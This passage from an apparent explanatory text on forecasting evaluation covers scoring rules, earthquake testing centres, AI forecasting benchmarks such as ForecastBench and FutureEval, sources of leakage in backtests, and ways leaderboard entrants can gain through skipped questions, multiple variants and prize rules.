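A proper scoring rule stays proper if its weights are set beforehand, but it may not if they depend on what happens. Suppose a scorer counts the first riot in a wave and drops weeks with later riots, but keeps the quiet weeks. In the week after a riot, the true chance of another is 40%, but the week is scored only if there is no riot, so the best forecast is 0%. To avoid this, the scorer has to drop or keep that week regardless of whether a riot occurs.

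Several events in one window cause a related error. In the Chinese contest, assuming independence gave a 63% chance of at least one quake a week, but only half the weeks had any. An agent that said 50% every week would gain an average of 0.036 nats a week against the 63% baseline, without knowing anything about any particular week. For yes-or-no questions, p0 should come from the share of past windows with at least one event. For alarms, the scorer should say in advance whether five quakes inside one alarm count as five hits or one.

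### Stopping when the result looks good

A scorer who checks the results every week and stops at the first significant lead will eventually find one, even if the two agents are equally good. Statisticians have designed tests that stay valid whenever the scorer stops, but these tests set a higher threshold for significance. Kotawala found that such a test roughly doubled the threshold on the leaderboard data. If the threshold rises from the usual 1.96 standard errors to 3.9, the sample needed for the same chance of detecting a lead nearly triples.

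The Kelly gambler from the section on betting provides a test of this kind. If the baseline is right, the gambler's expected fortune stays at 1 after every bet, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Agent B's fortune grew 87-fold on the riot forecasts. Under the baseline, the chance of growth that large is at most one in 87, however often the scorer looked.

This reasoning requires each bet to be fair given the results before it, so forty questions that one election settles can't count as forty bets in a row. Suppose the baseline gives each of them 50%, an agent says 80%, and all forty resolve yes. Betting the whole fortune on each in turn would multiply it by 1.6 forty times, a total factor of about 146 million. Splitting the fortune equally among the forty questions multiplies it by 1.6 once. That bet is fair however closely the outcomes are linked, and the gambler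 can carry the resulting fortune forward to the next cluster.

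## Running the test before the outcomes are known

Publishing the baseline, the list of clusters and the stopping date protects a result only if nobody can change them after seeing the outcomes. In a *prospective test*, forecasters submit their forecasts and the scorer publishes the rules before the outcomes exist. In a *backtest*, the scorer uses past events and tries to hide later information from the forecaster. After years of disputes over earthquake prediction methods such as VAN and RTP, seismologists set up an organisation to run prospective tests.

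### The earthquake testing centre

A *testing centre* collects or runs forecasts under rules set in advance and scores them all the same way. The best-known example is the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group that grew out of a five-year experiment in California.

Zechar and Zhuang describe how, before the experiment began, the Californian working group defined the region, chose the earthquake catalogue for recording the outcomes, set a minimum magnitude of 4.95, and proposed the tests. It also chose the algorithm that would pick out the main shocks, so that nobody could argue later about whether a particular quake was an aftershock. The forecast period ran from 1 January 2006 to 31 December 2010. Researchers submitted 17 forecasts without seeing one another's, 11 for main shocks only and six for all quakes. Each forecast gave the expected number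 of quakes in every cell of a grid with 7,682 map squares and 41 magnitude steps, 314,962 cells in all.

Over the five years, 31 target quakes struck, and the algorithm classed 20 of them as main shocks. More than 99.99% of the cells stayed empty. A forecast by Helmstetter and colleagues did best on main shocks. Among the forecasts of all quakes, the parimutuel score put one by Holliday and colleagues first and Helmstetter's second. Information gain reversed that order, but the difference was not significant because, even with everything fixed in advance, five years produced too few quakes to show which of the two was better.

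The Collaboratory then automated the forecasting. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona et al., 2025) describes 25 models from nine research groups in Europe, California, Japan and New Zealand. From August 2007 to August 2018, the models forecast Californian earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 and above for the next 24 hours, on a fixed grid. They produced more than 50,000 daily forecasts, roughly half of what they would have produced if all 25 had run for the whole period. Because the models ran without human help, no researcher could skip an inconvenient day or adjust a forecast after a large shock.

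Anyone can download the forecasts and score them with the pyCSEP toolkit, so the archive is also a baseline for newer models. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) ran a more advanced model over the same years in *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*. The new model simulated each day 100,000 times, using only earlier quakes as input, and had a positive information gain over the old models in most periods. During swarms, which are bursts of quakes with no dominant main shock, it did no better than some of them and sometimes did worse. But the new model was backtested, whereas the old ones were tested prospectively. Its developers published it in 2017, after most of the quakes had happened, so part of its gain could come from hindsight in its design.

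### The same design for AI agents

An organiser can copy most of this for AI agents. Suppose a test asks agents each month to estimate the chance of 25 or more protest deaths in each of fifty countries, using the fictional Protest Monitor from the section on writing questions.

1. The organiser writes the questions by a published rule, and nobody with an entry in the test takes part. Here one template covers every country. ForecastBench uses templates like this to turn public databases into questions.
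2. Before the first forecast, the organiser publishes every p0, the clusters, the score, the length of the test and the code for the final analysis.
3. Each entrant registers a fixed agent. The record names the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the number of runs per question and the way the agent combines them. Any change creates a new entry with an empty record.
4. The organiser lists the tools that agents may use, and the agents log every search and page they read. If they may look at market prices, the market price has to be the baseline.
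5. All agents receive the questions at the same moment and answer by the same closing time, before the window opens. The organiser's server stamps each answer. An agent that answers a week late has read a week more news.
6. If an agent gives no answer by closing time, the server enters p0 for it.
7. After the window closes, a judge who hasn't seen the forecasts resolves each question from the named source and saves a dated copy of the page.
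8. The organiser publishes every forecast, including those of agents whose developers withdrew them. Otherwise a developer can enter five agents and drop the four that start badly.

The number of runs matters because a frozen agent can give different forecasts for the same question, and a developer who may choose among runs after submission has more chances to look right. Liptay and colleagues ran the same Claude Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38% of the questions, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%.

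### What a company's interface rules out

The Collaboratory could run the same code every day for years. When an AI model is available only through a company's interface, a testing centre can store the agent's prompt and code but not the model. It can't confirm which model answered, and it can't run the model again after the company retires it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that most providers keep the weights of a named version fixed after release. But companies can change the instructions they give the model. The Claude app's instructions reportedly told the model that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although its training data ended in November 2024.

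A centre can detect some changes by asking every agent the same fixed set of old questions at the start and end of the test. If the answers shift by more than they normally do between runs, something has changed. The centre can also include an agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, so that it can rerun at least one entry years later. The web will have changed by then, so the rerun agent will find different pages unless the centre has stored the original ones.

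AI models are also replaced too quickly for a ten-year test. The best in-house bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament ran on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the time the results came out in September. An AI testing centre therefore has to measure a succession of models, and it can compare them only if its question rules and baselines stay the same.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench began in 2024 with 17 language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and now accepts entries that use search, extra training or several models together. Half of an entry's score comes from market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half comes from dataset questions, which ForecastBench generates from templates and data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The system adds new questions and outcomes every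 night, according to Epoch AI.

An entry joins the main table 50 days after submission. A preliminary table ranks it once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 entries stood above the superforecasters on the preliminary table. On the main table, it could not distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the system at least this far behind 41% of the time. The figure was 16% and 15% for two entries from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time any named system had done so.

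The test found no clear difference, but this does not show that there is none. Because the superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024, the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, which becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also points out that most resolved questions are short-term.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes two further objections. First, some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a database, so a lead on market questions is weaker evidence of skill at judging unusual events than it seems. Second, the leading systems may be copying market prices. Dominus partly answers the second objection. In August 2026, Cassi's system scored 5.67 points above an entrant who copied the displayed price, and the superforecasters scored 4.67 above.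 But none of the 527 entries that Dominus tested demonstrably beat the market price, so these leads don't prove that any system adds something to it.

### FutureEval

Metaculus has run tournaments for AI bots since 2024, now under the name FutureEval, and in most of them a group of professional forecasters has answered some of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then chose the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals hadn't answered, combined their forecasts and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts on the other 99. Picking the ten best bots on the same 99 questions would have selected partly for luck.

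The bots forecast each question once. They don't have to update, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*, so a bot's score reflects the information it had at the time of that forecast.

The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals. Zero is a tie, and 100 points equal one nat of log score on a yes-or-no question. The intervals up to 2025 appear in *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses.

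| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would appear 93.5% of the time. The interval is also consistent with either team being about six points better, so the summer round does not prove that the teams are equally good.

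The bots showed no steady progress in the first four seasons, and a constant gap of −15 would fit all four intervals. The gap then narrowed sharply between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The change from spring to summer is well within chance (p = 0.784). Even so, nine of the ten individual professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. With 274 bots in the summer round, some will rank high by luck, which makes those four results more impressive and the bots' high places less so.

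Open contests give looser evidence. In the Metaculus Cup, where bots and people compete directly, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests, though he works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring cup.

### Why backtests leak

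Live tests are slow, so developers also test on past events. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, several papers have claimed, based on such backtests, that language models beat superforecasters, but many of those papers acknowledge leaks of later information.

A question's inclusion in a test set can reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If someone in 2025 tests a model only on questions that have already resolved, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have come before 2026. Likewise, "Will Sudan have a civil war before 2036?" can have resolved by 2024 only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way.

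Those shares are large enough to matter when comparing good agents. The best single agent in Liptay and colleagues' test had a Brier score of 0.131. If an agent like that knew the answers to 3.8% of typical questions, its score would improve by about 0.005. At 10%, it would improve by 0.013, slightly more than the gap between the best and second-best agents.

Questions written from old news articles can also hint at their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Even weak classifiers that exploited such clues were right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions from that dataset.

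Search engines also leak outcomes, even with a date limit, because pages keep their original date after an update and sidebars show current headlines. In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), an agent with its clock set to 30 January was forecasting the silver medallist's country in the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics. It searched Brave for pages from January and got one dated 9 January that listed the medallists of the February race. The ranking of results can also leak information, even when every page is dated correctly. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returns pages about American politics near the top, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021.

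A model may also remember the outcome. Companies publish a cutoff date for training data, but later training can add newer information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions that resolve after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. Waiting until after release is safer, but it removes much of the speed that made the backtest attractive.

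### Replaying the past

Three recent projects try to seal these leaks by controlling what the agent can read.

In October 2025, while the questions were still open, Liptay and colleagues stored about 10,100 web pages for each question, and their agents now search only those pages. Every agent has access to the same evidence, and a developer can repeat the test at any time. With 1,417 questions, the test can detect differences of about 0.004 in the Brier score. When Liptay and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro and changed nothing else, the score improved by 0.009.

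But the set becomes less useful as newer models are trained on data that includes the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7, with training data up to January 2026, appeared to know some of them. Wang and colleagues add that the agent sees the saved pages in the order Google's current search ranks them, so a page that mattered only later can appear near the top. Liptay and colleagues support the method by noting that their agents were more accurate than agents with access to the live web. This shows that the stored pages hold enough evidence to forecast well, but it doesn't rule out leaks, which would also raise accuracy.

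Wang and colleagues build their tests after the outcomes are known. Half of each search's results come from an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date. The other half come from the live web, where a language model checks each page for later information without seeing the question. In web-only runs, the checker withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. In a sample of 3,087 pages, a more careful version of the checker found 14 that had passed but contained later information. At that rate, an agent's searches would turn up about 0.6 such pages per question. Most of them probably have no bearing on the answer, but one that does could help a forecast a great deal. Without any search, the best model scored only 55.0 on the Brier Index, so the models don't seem to have memorised the outcomes.

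Goel and colleagues' simulation advances one day at a time. Agents start on 24 December 2025 with 7.1 million news articles and 330 questions that resolve by 28 March 2026. Each simulated day brings new articles and some answers, and the agents may revise their forecasts. They have no internet connection and can see only articles up to the simulated date. GPT 5.5 did best, and its top answer was correct for 25% of the questions.

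This design measures how well an agent updates its forecasts, which a test with a single forecast date can't do. When Goel and colleagues instead asked GPT 5.5 each question afresh, one day before the question resolved, it got 31.2% right. Its earlier forecasts seem to have held it back when it had to update them, although the fresh test also let it concentrate on one question at a time.

The filtering in that test also has drawbacks. Goel and colleagues moved each resolution date back to the first day on which public evidence settled the answer, which removes questions that look like forecasts but whose answers were already public. They also dropped questions that a model still answered wrongly after the event with full web access, since the recorded answer might be wrong. This probably also removes some genuine surprises that received little coverage. Only 3% of the 10,000 or more source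 articles led to a question in the final set.

Replays are a good way to choose between two versions of an agent, because both see the same evidence and any leak affects them similarly. But a developer who keeps tuning on the same past questions will overfit to them, and Liptay and colleagues warn that their best system may have been overfit in this way. To show that an agent beats people or markets, a developer needs a live test.

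### Simulated worlds

Outcomes in a simulated world can't leak, because they don't exist until somebody runs the simulation. *ForecastBench-Sim* uses a city-building game, a strategy game and a model of an epidemic. The software runs a world to a chosen point and generates a report on its state and questions about its future. It then restarts the world from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a fire breaks out in 150 of those runs, the true chance is about 15%, and the test can score a forecast against that figure instead of a single yes or no.

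This approach is most useful for rare events, since on real questions it can take thousands of forecasts to tell a good estimate from a forecast of "never". In the city game, events with a true chance of up to 5% had an average true chance of 1.5%, but each of the 24 models gave them an average forecast between 5% and 30%. Live tests would have needed many years to show this so clearly.

It is less certain that skill in a game carries over to the real world. The models' simulation scores correlated at 0.90 with their FutureEval scores and 0.86 with their scores on Prophet Arena, another live benchmark. But more capable models tend to do better on every test, and after the researchers controlled for general capability, the remaining correlations were positive but could have been due to chance. The models ran on their lowest reasoning settings where possible, so these results probably understate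 what they can do. A simulation also can't test whether an agent finds the right news story or knows how a particular parliament works.

### Scoring without outcomes

*Proxy scores* also avoid the wait for outcomes, by comparing each forecast with the combined forecast of other models. In *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, Hege and Kutyniok (2026) convert the other models' probabilities to log odds, average them and move the result further from 50%. If three models forecast 60%, 70% and 80%, averaging their log odds gives 71%. Doubling the averaged log odds would then raise the proxy to 85%.

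Hege and Kutyniok report that proxy scores correlate strongly with Brier scores from resolved questions. The proxy scores predict a model's later performance almost as well as Brier scores do and vary less over time. A plain mean or median can work poorly, so the choice of average matters.

The score's weakness is that it measures agreement with a crowd. If r is the proxy, a squared-error score of (p − r)² is best when p equals r, whatever the true chance is. Suppose an agent has found a court filing that cuts the chance in the example to 20%, and the other models have missed it. If the agent reports 20%, it gets a proxy penalty of 0.43, but if it repeats the crowd's 85%, it gets none. On real outcomes, its expected Brier score would be 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.59 for repeating the crowd's forecast. The proxy therefore penalises an agent for using information the others lack. It can give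 a quick first ranking of new models, but using it as a training reward would teach the models to copy one another.

### Skipped questions

Even a live test with frozen agents leaves entrants some ways to improve their scores without forecasting better. One is to skip hard questions.

Scoring agents only on the questions they all answered shrinks the test. If eight agents each skip a random 10%, only about 43% of the questions remain. This method also lets any agent remove a question from everyone's score by declining it. Filling in p0 for each skipped question avoids both problems, but it treats an agent that refuses political questions for safety reasons the same as one that has nothing to add.

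FutureEval ranks bots by total score, so a skipped question adds nothing. In spring 2026, two bots had average scores high enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 questions. Ranking by total score encourages good bots to answer every question. But a bot that is likely to do worse than the others on a question still gains by skipping it, and its total doesn't reflect that weakness. The organiser should publish the number of questions each bot answered next to its score.

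In Goel and colleagues' simulation, silence also scores zero, but an honest forecaster has no reason to stay silent. If it gives its best answer a probability of q and believes that figure, it expects to score

q(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − q)q² = q²,

which is never negative. Even so, the agents built on open-weight models scored below zero in their standard software, which means that their probabilities were badly calibrated. Qwen3.6 Plus registered forecasts on only 36.7% of the questions, which limited its losses. Goel and colleagues also ranked the agents on the questions that all of them had answered, and the order matched the main ranking.

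### Entering many variants

A developer who enters twenty versions of one agent has twenty chances at a good result. The spring 2026 winner at FutureEval averaged 18.9 points a question, with a standard error of about 1.9. If twenty equally good bots had independent errors of that size, the top scorer would finish about 3.5 points above its true level on average. Versions of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this expected excess. It falls to about 1.1 points with a correlation of 0.91, the figure from FutureSearch's test of one model in two frameworks. That is still more than the 0.6-point gap between the top two bots' averages.

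Deliberate variants are more powerful. Before a close election, a developer can enter one agent that assumes the left will win and another that assumes the right will win, and one of them will appear very skilled. Sixteen entries can cover every combination of results in four such elections.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole leaderboard. If all 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus tested had exactly matched the market price in skill, about 26 would still have appeared to beat it by chance at the usual 5% threshold, which is why Dominus corrected for the number of tests. An organiser can reduce these false positives by having each developer name one main entry before the test starts. The table can still include the other entries, marked as variants, and the final report should count them all.

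### Prizes

A prize only for first place rewards risk, because second place and last place pay the same. The gambler in the coin example in the last section had a worse expected score than the honest agent but beat it half the time.

Metaculus's rule of paying by the square of a bot's total score is milder. If a bot answers n independent questions with an average score of m and a standard deviation of s, the expected square of its total is

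n²m² + ns².

The first term rewards skill and the second rewards luck. For the spring winner, with 288 questions, m was 18.9 and s was about 32, so luck accounted for about 1% of the expected prize. Doubling s by gambling would have added about 3%, but losing 0.3 points a question by doing so would have cancelled the gain. The rule therefore gives a strong bot little reason to gamble.

Suppose, by contrast, that a weak bot averages one point a question with the same spread. Doubling the spread would nearly triple its expected prize. Even if gambling also lowered its average to zero, its expected prize would still rise by about 85%. Clusters of correlated questions make the problem worse for every bot. If one election settled forty of the 288 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the luck term would be almost four times as large.

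An organiser can remove the incentive entirely by dividing the prize money so that each entrant's payment rises in a straight line with its own score. With N entrants and a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the mean Brier score, each entrant can receive

(1 + own score − average score of the others)/N

of the pool. The shares add up to exactly 100%, and since nobody can change the others' scores, honest forecasting gives the best expected payment. But the rule hardly rewards skill. If ten entrants share $50,000 and the best scores 0.88 against an average of 0.80 for the others, it receives $5,400, when an equal split would have paid $5,000. The rule also pays people just for entering, so a developer with ten variants would collect ten shares. It works only if the organiser allows one entry per developer.
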